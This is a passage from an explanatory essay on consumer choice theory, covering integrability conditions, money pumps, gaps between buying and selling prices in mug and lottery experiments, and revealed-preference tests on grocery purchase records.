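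However, agents don't draw their rates at random from all smooth rules. One that calculates every rate from a single utility function will satisfy the condition exactly. The result is more worrying for an agent that learns or estimates each rate separately, because small independent errors will usually break the symmetry. The amount it could lose may still be very small, as it is at *k* = 0.99. Hosoya wants economists to recognise that they make a strong assumption whenever they model a person as maximising utility, but he does not conclude that they should drop the condition.

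### Diminishing rates are a separate requirement

An agent can satisfy Ville's condition even if its rates increase. In Hosoya's example, *g*(*x*) = *x*, the agent values each good in proportion to the amount it has. The collector whose utility was apples² + oranges² has these same rates. Because he has a utility function, no trader can lead him through a losing cycle of trades.

He does violate a different condition, which Hosoya calls the weak weak axiom. Suppose a second bundle is worth less than the first at the values the agent has when holding the first. The axiom then requires the first to be worth more than the second at the values the agent has when holding the second. When the collector has two apples and one orange, he values his own bundle at 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 and a bundle of one apple and two oranges at 4. When he has one apple and two oranges, he again values his own bundle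 at 5 and the other at 4.

This affects what he does in a market, though it does not let a trader exploit him. Suppose apples and oranges cost $1 each and he has $2 to spend. With one of each, his rate equals the market's, so he sees no small trade worth making. Yet this is the worst way to spend his $2. It gives him a utility of 2, while one and a half apples and half an orange would give him 2.5. If he happens to have slightly more apples than oranges, he will exchange oranges for apples until he has no oranges left.

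Hosoya proves that a consumer who keeps making small improvements must satisfy both conditions to be sure of settling at the right point under every method of finding improvements. His definition of settling does not cover paths on which some good runs out. If Ville's condition fails, some method makes the consumer circle forever. He leaves open whether such a consumer could circle while always spending the whole budget.

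Aguiar and Serrano (2022), in *Slutsky Matrix Symmetry*, describe a shopper who behaves like the collector and buys goods in quantities proportional to their prices. At prices of $2 and $1, with $5 to spend, this shopper buys two of the first good and one of the second, although one of the first and two of the second would have cost only $4. When the prices are reversed, so are the quantities. These choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, because the shopper buys each bundle when the other is cheaper.

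Diminishing rates do not guarantee symmetry either. Aguiar and Serrano's second shopper sets aside part of her income for a third good, and divides the rest equally between the first two. The share she sets aside is

*c* × *p*₂ ÷ (*p*₁ + *p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the prices of the first two goods. If all prices are equal and *c* is one half, she spends a quarter of her income on the third good. For any *c* between 0 and 1, her choices meet the requirement that corresponds to diminishing rates but fail the symmetry condition. The price of the third good has no effect on how much she buys of the first, while the price of the first affects how much she buys of the third, and adjusting her income to compensate for the price changes does not make the two effects equal.

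By contrast, the repaired baker's rate for apple-orange pairs rises as he holds more of both fruits, yet no trader can lead him through a cycle of trades that leaves him worse off. With one apple and one orange, he would give two plums per pair for a little more of both, and with two of each he would give four.

Border's *The "Integrability Problem"* (2003) separates the two requirements in the same way when it reconstructs a utility function from a shopper's purchases. Symmetry ensures that the differential equations for the function have a solution. The other requirement, together with some technical assumptions, ensures that the purchases maximise the function.

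### Pareto and the order of consumption

The integrability problem, as economists call it, is to find a utility function behind someone's exchange rates or purchases. It is named for integration, which the usual arguments use to recover the function (Katzner 2018, *Integrability of Demand*). Suda credits Antonelli, who also stated the symmetry condition, with first formulating the problem in 1886.

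Pareto took up the problem in 1892. He assumed that people can judge small changes in utility, and said that a total utility function exists if its rates of change equal the marginal utilities of the goods. He wrote this condition for two goods, and later economists, including George Stigler, thought he had made a mistake, because two goods need no condition. Suda defends him by arguing that if marginal utilities are measurable amounts of satisfaction, and not just a way of expressing exchange rates, they have to satisfy a condition even with two goods.

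If we treat the baker's values for apples and oranges as amounts of satisfaction, then starting from one of each, getting an orange and then an apple adds 1 + 2 = 3 units. Getting the apple first adds only 1 + 1 = 2, so no single total can match both orders. But if only the ratio of the two values matters, apples + ln(oranges) is a valid utility function. Suda finds that by 1893 Pareto had correctly stated that utility in this weaker sense requires no condition when there are two goods.

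In 1906 the mathematician Vito Volterra reviewed Pareto's new textbook. He liked the book, but noticed that its mathematical appendix assumed a total utility function always exists, even with three or more goods. Pareto accepted the criticism. In his reply he connected cases where no such function exists with the order in which a person consumes goods. He developed the idea further in the book's 1909 French edition.

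Someone may enjoy a meal more if the courses come in one order than in another. Scapparone (2009), in *Order of consumption and measurability of utility*, examines the case that interested Pareto, in which total utility depends on the order but marginal utilities depend only on the amounts. Pareto claimed that utility is then measurable, meaning we can choose only its zero point and unit. Scapparone shows that Pareto's 1906 proof fails because it tacitly assumes that order doesn't matter. His 1909 proof is correct but incomplete, and Scapparone gives another proof.

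McLaren answers the worry about order by imagining a consumer who acquires goods in one order and then sells them back by a different route. If her tastes haven't changed, he argues, she should value what she started with exactly as before, so the round trip should leave her with no net gain or loss. This explains why we would expect symmetry from a sensible consumer, but it can't show that every consumer has it, since the baker loses a plum on his round trip even though his tastes don't change.

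Pareto's exception is real only if the person can return to his earlier holdings. If the baker eats an orange and an apple, he may well enjoy them more in one order than in the other. But he can't sell fruit he has eaten, so nobody can use the difference to lead him through a closed cycle of trades. A restaurant might charge him three plums to serve the fruit in the order he prefers and two for the other order, but the extra plum would buy him extra pleasure.

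If he instead stores the fruit and can resell it, a trader could bring him to two apples and two oranges by both routes and ask for his exchange rates each time. If his answers differ, the amounts of fruit do not fully describe his state. His state also depends on the order of his purchases, so the four trades may not have returned him to where he started. If his answers are the same, the amounts do fully describe his state, and the trader can take another plum from him.

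Pareto's case is of the second kind, because the marginal utilities do not depend on the order. It is harmless when the goods are eaten, but would create a money pump if they were stored and could be traded again. So the order of consumption can mean that a person's total satisfaction is not a function of amounts alone, but it doesn't justify inconsistent rates for goods that can be resold.

Some economists have thought history matters much more widely. Oliveira and Portella trace this idea through the work of Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who also doubted that people have the mental abilities needed to choose transitively. In Mirowski and Hands's collection *Agreement on Demand* (2006), Hands describes how some writers turned the integrability problem into a radical criticism of standard choice theory. If history affects a person's rates, a full description of the state may be too long to use,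 but that wouldn't make the baker's rule any safer.

### The easily cheated consumer

In 1946 Ville introduced his condition, which replaced an equation between rates of change with a statement about trades a person would accept. Gardes and Garrouste, in *Jean Ville's contribution to the integrability debate*, argue that economists at the time did not appreciate its importance.

Paul Samuelson had a similar idea in 1950, after finding that his weak axiom could not settle the integrability problem. He imagined a consumer who is indifferent between bundles A and B, between B and C, and between C and a smaller copy of A. This consumer, whom Samuelson called "easily cheated", accepts three swaps and ends with less of everything.

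The baker is one of these people. He starts again with one apple, one orange and ten plums. He buys an orange for one plum, then an apple for two. Next he sells apples and oranges together, in equal amounts and a little at a time. The price starts at three plums per pair and falls to two as his oranges run down to one. He gets 2.5 plums for the whole pair, which leaves him with one apple, one orange and 9.5 plums, half a plum fewer than he started with. If he sells slightly more, he returns to his original proportions with about 0.958 apples, 0.958 oranges and 9.58 plums, a loss of around 4% of each fruit.

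Samuelson assumed that an indifference curve exists between any two bundles when the consumer uses only mixtures of them. Hosoya proves that it does, and shows that anyone who violates Ville's condition can lose in a cycle of three stages, each using only mixtures of two bundles. A trader therefore never needs a longer cycle, though one may be more convenient.

Hurwicz and Richter (1979), in *Ville Axioms and Consumer Theory*, proved that Ville's condition is equivalent to symmetry when rates are smooth. They preferred Ville's version because it has an obvious behavioural meaning. They also proved that Ville's condition does not imply even the weak axiom, as the shopper who buys in proportion to price illustrates.

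Aguiar and Serrano are less satisfied with the behavioural meaning, because when a shopper's purchases change continuously, a moment at which the change looks like an improvement doesn't reveal a preference for one bundle over another. This objection matters when we have only a record of purchases at market prices. It is weaker when a trader proposes swaps and the agent accepts or refuses them, because each acceptance is a choice between two definite bundles. The baker makes four such choices, and each swap can be as large as a whole fruit.

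A version with separate jumps also avoids the objection for purchases. Suppose someone buys one bundle when a second would have been cheaper, buys the second when a third would have been cheaper, and so on back to the first. Each purchase reveals a preference, and the preferences form a circle. In *A Rockafellar theorem for cyclically quasi-monotone maps*, De Pascale and Pegon (2026) study rules that allow no such circle. They prove that if the values change smoothly and are never all zero, a single function accounts for them, and its level surfaces curve in the way that diminishing rates require. Their condition therefore covers both of Hosoya's requirements. The collector fails it in two steps, going from two apples and one orange to one apple and two oranges and back, even though no sequence of small improvements could lead him round a circle.

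## Buying prices and selling prices

The baker lost a plum because he paid two plums for an apple and later sold an apple for one. Many people instead want more money to part with a thing than they would have paid to get it. An agent's buying price is the most it would pay for a thing, and its selling price is the least it would accept to part with it. Economists also call these willingness to pay and willingness to accept. Lozada (2024), in *A Neoclassical Theory of Use Value and its application to Social Decision-Making*, notes that many environmental economics textbooks treat a large gap between the two as irrational, but argues that rational people can have such gaps.

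Suppose a woman's utility is the number of dollars she has, multiplied by 1.25 if she also owns a certain mug. With $100 and no mug, her utility is 100. Paying $20 for the mug would leave her with $80 and a utility of 80 × 1.25 = 100, so $20 is her buying price. With $100 and the mug, her utility is 125. Without the mug she would need $125 to be as well off, so her selling price is $25.

She has more when she sets her selling price ($100 and a mug) than when she sets her buying price ($100 alone). If she starts with $100 and buys the mug for $20, she has $80 and the mug, and her selling price is then exactly $20.

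| Holdings | Utility | Price for the mug |
|---|---|---|
| $100, no mug | 100 | buys for up to $20 |
| $80 and the mug | 100 | sells for $20 or more |
| $125, no mug | 125 | buys for up to $25 |
| $100 and the mug | 125 | sells for $25 or more |

If she buys the mug for $20 and sells it back for $20, she ends up with the money she started with. A trader who charged her less would lose money by buying the mug back. If she paid only $10, she would have $90 and the mug, and would want at least $22.50 to give it back.

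### Wealth and substitutes

Each selling price in the table is also the woman's buying price when she has more money and no mug. For example, she is indifferent between having $100 with the mug and $125 without it. So she would sell the mug for $25 if she had it and $100, and she would pay up to $25 for one if she had $125 and no mug. Horowitz and McConnell (2000), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay and the Income Effect*, show that this is true of any utility function, and credit the economist Robert Sugden with the relation they build on it.

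An agent with a utility function therefore has different buying and selling prices at the same wealth only if its buying price depends on its wealth. Suppose the mug added 20 to the woman's utility instead of multiplying it. Her utility would then be quasilinear, meaning an extra dollar is worth the same to her however rich she is. Her buying and selling prices would both be $20, whether she had $100 or $1 million.

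When wealth does matter, the size of the gap also depends on what else she could have in place of the mug. Hanemann (1991), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, showed that the gap depends on the ratio of how strongly demand for the good rises with income to how easily other goods can replace it. Even a modest effect of income can therefore produce a large gap if the good has no close substitute.

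If a shop sells identical mugs for $6, the woman's buying and selling prices are both $6, because she can always buy a mug there or replace one she has sold. Suppose instead the shop sells only plain cups at $6. Owning a cup is as good to her as having 1.2 times her money, but she gains nothing from owning both a cup and the mug. With $100 and no mug, she would pay up to $9.76 for the mug. With $100 and the mug, she would sell it for $10.17. The gap between her buying and selling prices shrinks from 25% to about 4%.

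For something irreplaceable, the gap can be very large. If a medicine multiplied her utility by five, she would pay at most $80 of her $100 for it, but would not sell it for less than $400. Her wealth limits what she can pay but not what she can ask for. Lozada therefore prefers the phrase "willingness and ability to pay". A poor family may mind polluted air as much as anyone but be able to pay little to escape it.

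The gap also depends on how much of a good changes hands. The cook's gap was wide because one mushroom was half of all she had. Lozada proves that for small changes both prices approach the marginal rate of substitution times the amount. But a fraction of a mug is useless, so an experimenter who uses mugs has to compare prices for whole ones.

### The mug experiments

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave Cornell coffee mugs to every other student in a class of 44. The university bookstore sold the mugs for $6. Owners marked on a form the prices at which they would sell, and the other students marked the prices at which they would buy with their own money. The experimenters then calculated the price at which supply met demand. They ran the market four times, then drew one round at random and carried out its trades.

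Seating determined who got a mug, so the students who liked the mugs best were as likely to be without one as to have one. About half of the 22 mugs should therefore have changed hands in each round, making about 44 trades over four rounds, but there were only nine. The median owner wanted $5.25 in every round, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 in the others.

The same students had already traded tokens under the same rules. The experimenters told each student how much cash they would get for a token, and the amount varied from student to student. Theory predicted 33 trades over three rounds, and the students made 33. So they understood the forms, and the effort of trading didn't put them off. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people valued a mug more because they owned it, which economists call the endowment effect. They did not expect this effect for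 things people hold only to resell, like the tokens.

Owners were also a mug richer than buyers, which is the reason for the gap in the calculation above. To rule out this explanation, the researchers added a third group, the choosers, who did not own a mug but could pick either a mug or a sum of money at each price. Choosers and sellers both go home with either a mug or the money, so they face the same decision in terms of final holdings.

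If the woman in the calculation were a chooser with $100, she would take the mug over any sum below $25, which would also be her lowest selling price. A utility function over holdings therefore predicts that choosers will match sellers, but in both experiments choosers were much closer to buyers.

| Median value of a mug | 77 students | 117 students |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | $7.12 | $7.00 |
| Choosers | $3.12 | $3.50 |
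| Buyers | $2.87 | $2.00 |

Wealth could explain the difference between choosers and buyers, which was 25 cents in one experiment and $1.50 in the other. It can't explain the rest of the gap between buyers and sellers, about $4 and $3.50, because choosers were as rich as sellers. The sellers differed from the choosers in that the experimenters had already handed them a mug and told them it was theirs.

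An earlier experiment by Knetsch, which Kahneman and colleagues also describe, used no money. Students in one class received a mug and could later swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate, and 89% kept the mug. In a second class, which started with the chocolate, only 10% swapped it for a mug. In a third class, which chose between the two, 56% took the mug. Every student ended with one mug or one bar, so no utility function that depends only on final holdings can explain why the classes differed so much. Predicting whether a student will swap also requires knowing which item the student already has.

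### Whether wealth can explain the gap elsewhere

Choosers are rare in this literature, but most experiments do report a buying price and a selling price, and those two numbers are enough for another test. Suppose that selling prices average $5.25 and buying prices average $2.25, and that the two groups have the same tastes and a utility function over holdings. A buyer with $5.25 more would then pay $5.25 for a mug instead of $2.25. On average, each extra dollar of wealth would add

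1 − (buying price ÷ selling price) = 1 − (2.25 ÷ 5.25) ≈ 0.57

dollars to her buying price. For the woman with the $20 and $25 prices, the formula gives 20 cents, which is correct, since she would always pay a fifth of her money for the mug. But hardly anyone who found $100 would raise their offer for a coffee mug by $57.

Horowitz and McConnell applied this test to 201 experiments from 45 studies. The goods included chocolates, hunting licences and sandwiches contaminated with pathogens.

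| Type of good | Average selling price ÷ buying price | Implied rise in buying price per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 10.4 | 90 cents |
| Health and safety | 10.1 | 90 cents |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.9 | 66 cents |
| Lotteries | 2.1 | 52 cents |
| All goods | 7.2 | 86 cents |

Some of the studies had asked people about their incomes, so Horowitz and McConnell could compare the implied figures with measured ones. In one, by Brookshire and Coursey, the buying price was about 0.3 cents higher for each extra dollar of income, while the gaps between buying and selling prices implied a rise of 59 to 99 cents.

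The order of the goods in the table fits Hanemann's account, since a public park has fewer substitutes than a pen. Direct tests also give it some support. *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Shogren, Shin and colleagues, 1994) found that the two prices converged for mugs and candy bars but not for a reduction in a health risk. *Experiments on the Difference between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1993) reports that a substitute narrowed the gap but did not close it.

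A lack of substitutes can't explain the standard theory's failure on the income test, because the link between the two prices holds for every utility function over holdings. If a unique good has a selling price ten times its buying price, the buying price has to rise steeply with wealth, and the studies that measured this found that it hardly rises. The average gap depends on which studies one includes, and later averages are lower. But even a ratio of three implies that the buying price rises by about 67 cents for each extra dollar of wealth.

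Horowitz and McConnell think their result could mean either that people don't have the preferences standard theory assumes, or that they do but answer the questions badly.

### Do people mean the prices they state?

Someone who is used to haggling may ask for more than their true selling price and offer less than their true buying price. Many experimenters guard against this by drawing the price at random after the subject has named one. The subject then trades at the drawn price if it is at least as good as the one they named. Suppose a mug is worth $5 to its owner, but she says she wants $7. If the drawn price is $6, she keeps a mug worth $5 to her when she could have had $6. Exaggerating makes no difference if the drawn price is below $5 or above $7, so she can only lose by it.

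Kahneman and colleagues used this method with 59 students, and the median prices were $5.75 for sellers and $2.25 for buyers. They doubted that practice would remove the gap. In Brookshire and Coursey's study, selling prices were 77 times buying prices in a hypothetical survey. The ratio fell to about six in the first auction with real money, before the subjects had any practice, and was still 5.6 in the last auction.

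A rule that rewards honest prices elicits them only if people understand the rule. Plott and Zeiler, in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, combined the precautions that earlier experimenters had used separately. They kept answers anonymous, explained at length why honest prices were best, and gave subjects paid practice before asking about mugs. Under these conditions they found no gap between buying and selling prices. They inferred that earlier gaps might reflect confusion about the procedure, and that those gaps therefore did not show that people value a thing more because they own it.

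The gap did appear in the practice rounds, which used lottery tickets. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden reran the experiment and confirmed that there was no gap for mugs but a persistent one for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, replied that they had only ever made a claim about mugs, though they conceded that their abstract should have been worded differently. They considered the lottery prices unreliable because subjects gave them while still learning the method, and many of the prices made no sense. They also pointed out that the new mug data agreed with theirs.

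In *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) tried to reproduce the earlier finding of no gap for mugs, but they found a gap. So whether a gap for mugs appears depends partly on the procedure, and no known procedure reliably removes it.

The gap for lottery tickets has held up better. For *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (2023), Chapman, Dean and colleagues ran four surveys with real payments, in which about 4,000 American adults priced the same kinds of ticket as buyers and as sellers. They found a gap in every survey and in every subgroup they examined. Economists usually attribute the gap to loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, but people who were more averse to losses in gambles did not have larger gaps.

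In the surveys, people's buying and selling prices for a ticket were also uncorrelated, or even had a weak negative correlation, and Chapman and colleagues found that noise in the answers didn't account for this. This result is harder to reconcile with a utility function over holdings. For a ticket worth a few dollars, wealth effects should be tiny, so each person's two prices should be almost equal, and someone who would pay more than most should also ask for more than most.

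They think caution is one of the explanations that fit best. Someone who is unsure whether a ticket is worth $2 or $5 might refuse to pay more than $2 for it or to sell it for less than $5. Two people with the same buying price could then have very different selling prices, depending on how unsure they are.

### Which price is higher

A trader can profit from someone whose buying price is higher than his selling price. Suppose a man with $100 and no mug will pay $20 for one, and once he has $80 and the mug, he will sell it for $15. The trader sells him the mug, buys it back, and gains $5. The man now has $95 and no mug, and if his prices are still about the same, the trader can do it again. No utility function fits both of his choices, because it would have to rank $80 with the mug at least as high as $100 without it, but no higher than $95 without it.

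This works only if the selling price is the one he has after paying for the mug. A selling price below a buying price doesn't show inconsistency if the two prices come from unrelated holdings. The woman in the first example would pay $20 for the mug when she had $100, and would sell it for $15 if she had only $60 and the mug. No trader can exploit that difference, because selling her the mug would leave her with $60 only if he charged $40, and she would refuse.

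Even at the same amount of money, a person's buying price can be higher than his selling price without a trader being able to profit from the difference. Suppose a commuter would pay less for a bus pass the richer he was, because he would take more taxis. Let his buying price be $30 minus a tenth of his money, so that with $100 he would pay $20. If he had $100 and a pass, he would sell the pass for about $18.18, because that is what he would pay for one if he had $118.18 and no pass. A trader can't make the $1.82 difference by selling him a pass and buying it back, because once the commuter has paid $20, he has $80 and a pass, and his selling price is exactly $20.

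*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that several small language models, when asked to price ordinary consumer goods, gave selling prices below their buying prices. The models stated prices but did not trade.

People usually set a higher price for selling something than for buying it. The gap protects them, as it protects a currency dealer, but it also leads to fewer trades, because they neither buy nor sell at prices in between. In *The art of the deal*, 64 people considered lottery tickets at the same set of prices, as buyers and as sellers. As buyers, they accepted about 40% of the offers. If their preferences had been the same in both roles, they would have sold in the other 60% of cases, but they sold in only 47%. So for about 13% of the offers, they would neither buy the ticket nor sell it.

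An agent can behave like this, and so have no utility function over holdings, without any risk of being pumped. Suppose a woman has ordinary values for goods but doubles the value of any good she would give up in a trade. If a mug is worth $3.50 to her, she will buy one for up to $3.50 and sell hers for no less than $7, much like the choosers and sellers in the larger of the two experiments. She prefers the mug to $5 only if she already owns it. Yet she would also accept each of her trades without the doubling, so none of them lowers the value of her holdings as measured by her ordinary values. A series of such trades therefore can't return her to her original holdings with something missing.

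She can still miss a sure gain, like the cook who refused both offers. If one person offers $6 for her mug and another will sell her an identical one for $4, she could make both trades and end up with a mug and $2 more, but she turns down the $6.

Her safety also depends on her underlying values being consistent. Suppose the baker from the previous section is similarly cautious and pays only 80% of what he thinks a fruit is worth and sells only for 120%. In the round of trades that used to lose him a plum, he now breaks even, paying 2.4 plums and getting 2.4 back. His margin also protects him in smaller rounds, because his original loss in those was a smaller share of what he paid. But the trader can still profit from a larger round. If the trader sells him two oranges and then two apples, and buys back the oranges before the apples, the baker pays 6.4 plums and gets back only 4.8.

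## Tests on purchase records and on people offered losing cycles

Most evidence about people's exchange rates comes from what they buy, and a shopper's prices, income and holdings usually change between purchases. Researchers therefore seldom have several rates from one set of holdings, but they may have a long list of the bundles someone bought and the prices at the time. They can use the method of revealed preference to test whether a single utility function could explain the whole list.

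Tests on purchase records rely on the inference that if a shopper buys one bundle when a second would have cost no more, she likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second would have cost less, she likes the first strictly more, because she could have bought the second and spent the difference on a little more of something.

### Two purchases that contradict each other

*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives an example with two goods, say apples and oranges. A shopper buys one apple and two oranges when apples cost $1 and oranges $2. Later, when apples cost $2 and oranges $1, she buys two apples and one orange.

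| | Cost of one apple and two oranges | Cost of two apples and one orange |
|---|---|---|
| First day | $5 (bought) | $4 |
| Second day | $4 | $5 (bought) |

On both days she bought the bundle that cost a dollar more. Her first purchase implies that she prefers the bundle with two oranges, and her second that she prefers the one with two apples, so no utility function fits both. Aguiar and Serrano's shopper, who buys goods in proportion to their prices, would make exactly these purchases.

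The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such circles at any length. It applies to chains of purchases in which the shopper could have afforded each bundle on the day she bought the one before it. If a chain leads back to its first bundle, GARP requires that none of the bundles she passed over was cheaper, at that day's prices, than the one she bought. Afriat proved in 1967 that a list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with every good explains it.

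The test can detect inconsistent choices only when a shopper's budgets cross. If her income doubles while prices stay the same, she can still afford everything she could before. As long as she spends all her money each time, her purchases before and after the increase can't contradict each other, however carelessly she chose them.

Lanier and colleagues describe how a trader could profit from the shopper in the table. On the first day he sells her the bundle she wants for $5 and buys the other one in the market for $4. On the second day he sells her that bundle for $5 and buys the first one back for $4. He ends up with $2 more and the same stock of fruit.

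But the shopper pays only market prices, and the trader could make the same $2 without her by selling an orange and buying an apple in the market on the first day, then doing the reverse on the second. The $2 is what she would have saved by buying the same two bundles in the opposite order, for $8 instead of $10.

To take money from her directly, a trader would have to offer her swaps. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) describes this as selling her upgrades. Her first purchase suggests that she would pay at least a dollar to exchange two apples and an orange for one apple and two oranges. Her second purchase suggests that she would pay at least a dollar to change back. If both are true at once, she will pay to swap back and forth, like the diner with the pizza.

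They may not be true, even if her tastes never change. The collector whose utility is apples² + oranges² could make the same two purchases if he looked only for small improvements, because his exchange rate at each bundle equals the market's. Both bundles give him a utility of 5, so he would pay nothing to exchange one for the other. He did not choose the best bundle he could afford, but no trader could lead him through a losing cycle of swaps. A violation of GARP therefore shows that someone did not choose the best affordable bundle by any fixed utility function, but it does not show which swaps they would accept.

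### A pump that catches a consistent buyer

Lanier and colleagues use a broader definition of a money pump than a closed cycle of accepted trades. They add up the trader's gains and losses over a circle of purchases and count it as a pump if the total is positive, even if the trader loses money on some days. They show that a record is free of pumps in this sense exactly when quasilinear utility fits it. In that case, we can describe the shopper as choosing each day the bundle whose utility exceeds its cost by the most.

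One half of the proof takes only a few lines. Write *p*·*x* for the cost of bundle *x* at prices *p*, and *U*(*x*) for its utility in dollars. If she bought *x*₁ at prices *p*₁ and *x*₂ at prices *p*₂, then

*U*(*x*₁) − *p*₁·*x*₁ ≥ *U*(*x*₂) − *p*₁·*x*₂ and

*U*(*x*₂) − *p*₂·*x*₂ ≥ *U*(*x*₁) − *p*₂·*x*₁.

When we add the two lines, the utilities cancel, which leaves

*p*₁·(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *p*₂·(*x*₂ − *x*₁) ≤ 0.

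The left side is the trader's total, so he can't make a profit. The same cancellation works for longer circles.

Quasilinear utility requires more than consistency. Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, list it among the axioms that economists often add to rationality. It requires that adding the same sum of money to both options never changes which one a person prefers. The woman who multiplies her dollars by 1.25 when she owns a certain mug breaks this rule. She prefers $100 alone to the mug and $75, which is worth 93.75 to her. With $100 added to each option, she prefers the mug and $175, which is worth 218.75, to $200 alone. Her preferences are consistent, since they follow a utility function, but an extra dollar adds more to her utility when she owns the mug.

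A record can fail the wider test for a similar reason. Suppose a buyer always spends half her money on apples and half on oranges. One day both cost $2 and she has $40, so she buys ten of each. Another day both cost $1 and she has $10, so she buys five of each.

| | Trader sells her | Trader buys in the market | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fruits at $2 | ten of each, for $40 | five of each, for $20 | $20 |
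| Both fruits at $1 | five of each, for $10 | ten of each, for $20 | −$10 |

The trader makes $10 in total, so the pump is $10 by Lanier and colleagues' measure. Yet the utility function apples × oranges explains both purchases, since anyone with that function does best by splitting their money equally between the two fruits. Her purchases also satisfy GARP, because they never form a circle of preferences. When she bought ten of each, she could have afforded five of each, but when she bought five of each, she had only $10 and ten of each would have cost $20.

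Quasilinear utility fails here because a dollar was not worth the same to her on both days. On the cheaper day, a dollar bought twice as much fruit, and she had less of it. If each further piece of fruit adds no more to her utility than the last, a dollar was worth at least twice as much to her that day.

Lanier and colleagues also interpret the $10 as the amount she could have saved on the same goods. She spent $50 on fifteen apples and fifteen oranges. If she had bought five of each at the high price and ten of each at the low price, she would have spent $40. They prove that the most a trader could make from a purchase record equals the least that a quasilinear shopper must have wasted. This amount is also the least waste we can attribute to a shopper who has a single budget for all the days and tries to maximize the sum of the days' utilities.

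This criticism is only fair if the buyer could have moved money between the days. She would have had to foresee the lower price and save $10 for it if the expensive day came first, or borrow if the cheap day did. She would also have had to accept less fruit on one day and more on the other. Lanier and colleagues give the example of someone who buys twice as much at twice the price because it is a festive season, and they do not think this need be irrational. And if the buyer's income fell between the two purchases for reasons she couldn't predict, a plan that uses her earlier wages doesn't show what she should have done.

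They therefore also consider a narrower kind of pump, in which the trader cannot lose money on any day. A record allows such a pump exactly when it violates GARP. The shopper who contradicted herself still yields $2 under this rule, but the buyer who splits her money equally yields nothing, because the trader had to lose $10 on the cheap day. Neither record is a closed cycle by the five-step test, because both shoppers received money and presumably ate the fruit.

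### Two years of grocery receipts

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), Echenique, Lee and Shum looked for such circles in real purchases. They used checkout scanner records of what 494 households bought at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. They grouped the food purchases by brand and into four-week periods, partly to reduce the effect of stocking up during sales. This gave each household 26 bundles, or 325 pairs of periods to compare.

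They found that 396 households, or 80%, violated GARP. All but one of these contradicted themselves within a single pair of periods, like the shopper in the first example. But the violations were few, with a median of two contradictory pairs among the households that had any.

The researchers proposed a money pump index to measure how serious the violations were. The index is the trader's profit from a circle of purchases divided by what the shopper spent on them. The shopper who could have saved $2 out of $10 has an index of 20%. They apply the index only to violations of GARP, so the buyer who splits her money equally has an index of zero.

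Among the violating households, the index averaged about 6%, or about $12.80 of the average monthly food bill of $213. It applies only to the periods in which a household contradicted itself, so the loss was a smaller share of spending over the full two years. A typical household with two contradictory pairs, covering four different periods, would have overspent at the shops by about $51 out of more than $5,500, or roughly 1%.

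The index was higher for older, poorer, less educated and smaller households. It also showed little sign of seasonal changes in taste. If people wanted ice cream more in summer, one might expect comparisons between summer and winter to produce unusually large violations. In a test that compared ice cream with all other food, the average was 1.5% between summer and winter, and 2.2% between winter and spring. But lower prices in the peak season could have hidden a change in tastes.

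### Mistakes, coupons and full cupboards

Some violations may come from errors in the data. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but shoppers paid other prices for about 14% of purchases, mainly because they had coupons. The researchers tested whether errors as large as the typical coupon discount could have produced the violations, and found no household whose index was too large to be explained this way. The test rejected this explanation in about 5% of cases only when they assumed errors a fifth as large.

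The test is lenient by design, so it could miss real inconsistencies. It also assumes that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household in every period of a circle, an assumption that failed for the buyer who splits her money equally. But this can't explain why every household passed, because if the assumption were wrong, some consistent households would tend to fail.

The scanners also don't show what a family already had at home. A household with a cupboard full of coffee will buy less of it than a household with the same tastes and an empty cupboard. Four-week periods reduce this problem, but coffee and sugar keep for longer than four weeks. So a household may seem to contradict itself only because the researcher left part of its holdings out of the state.

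Satisfying GARP is not good evidence of careful shopping either. Echenique and colleagues simulated shoppers who divided the households' budgets among the goods at random. On average, three or four of the 494 simulated shoppers violated GARP, compared with 396 of the real households. This is probably because someone who divides their money at random among hundreds of brands spends a small share on each, much like the buyer who splits her money equally. Real families buy a few brands and switch between them. Echenique and colleagues conclude that random choice is a poor benchmark for irrationality.

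### Measuring the size of a violation

With 26 purchases there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible circles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with two, three or four purchases. In a comment with the same title as the original paper, *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) proved that computing the average or median index over all circles is impractical for large data sets. They suggested using each household's largest and smallest index instead, which a computer can find quickly. Among the violating households, the largest index averages 9.4% and the smallest averages 3.4%.

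Kader has since found a way to estimate the original averages. The method puts a household's 26 periods in a random order, then closes every run of consecutive periods into a circle. It does the same with every pair of periods that are not next to each other, so one ordering gives 625 circles. Short circles turn up in more orderings than long ones, so the method weights each circle to correct for this. The estimates for most households had settled after about 1,200 random orderings.

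On the same supermarket data, Kader estimates the average index at 6.07%, while counting only the short circles gives 6.10%. The averages of the households' median indices are 5.87% and 5.92%, respectively. Leaving out the longer circles therefore made almost no difference.

Lanier and colleagues object to any averaging over circles. They extend their two-purchase example with a third purchase, of five-thirds of each fruit at the second day's prices. The three purchases contain four violations, worth $2, $1, $2 and $1, which average $1.50. If the shopper had bought very slightly fewer apples and more oranges in the third purchase, only the two $2 violations would remain. The average would then rise to $2, even though she contradicted herself less often. Using the largest violation is not ideal either, because a trader can sometimes earn more from two smaller circles that use different purchases.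 Their own measure is the total a trader would earn from the best plan, which a standard optimisation method can calculate.

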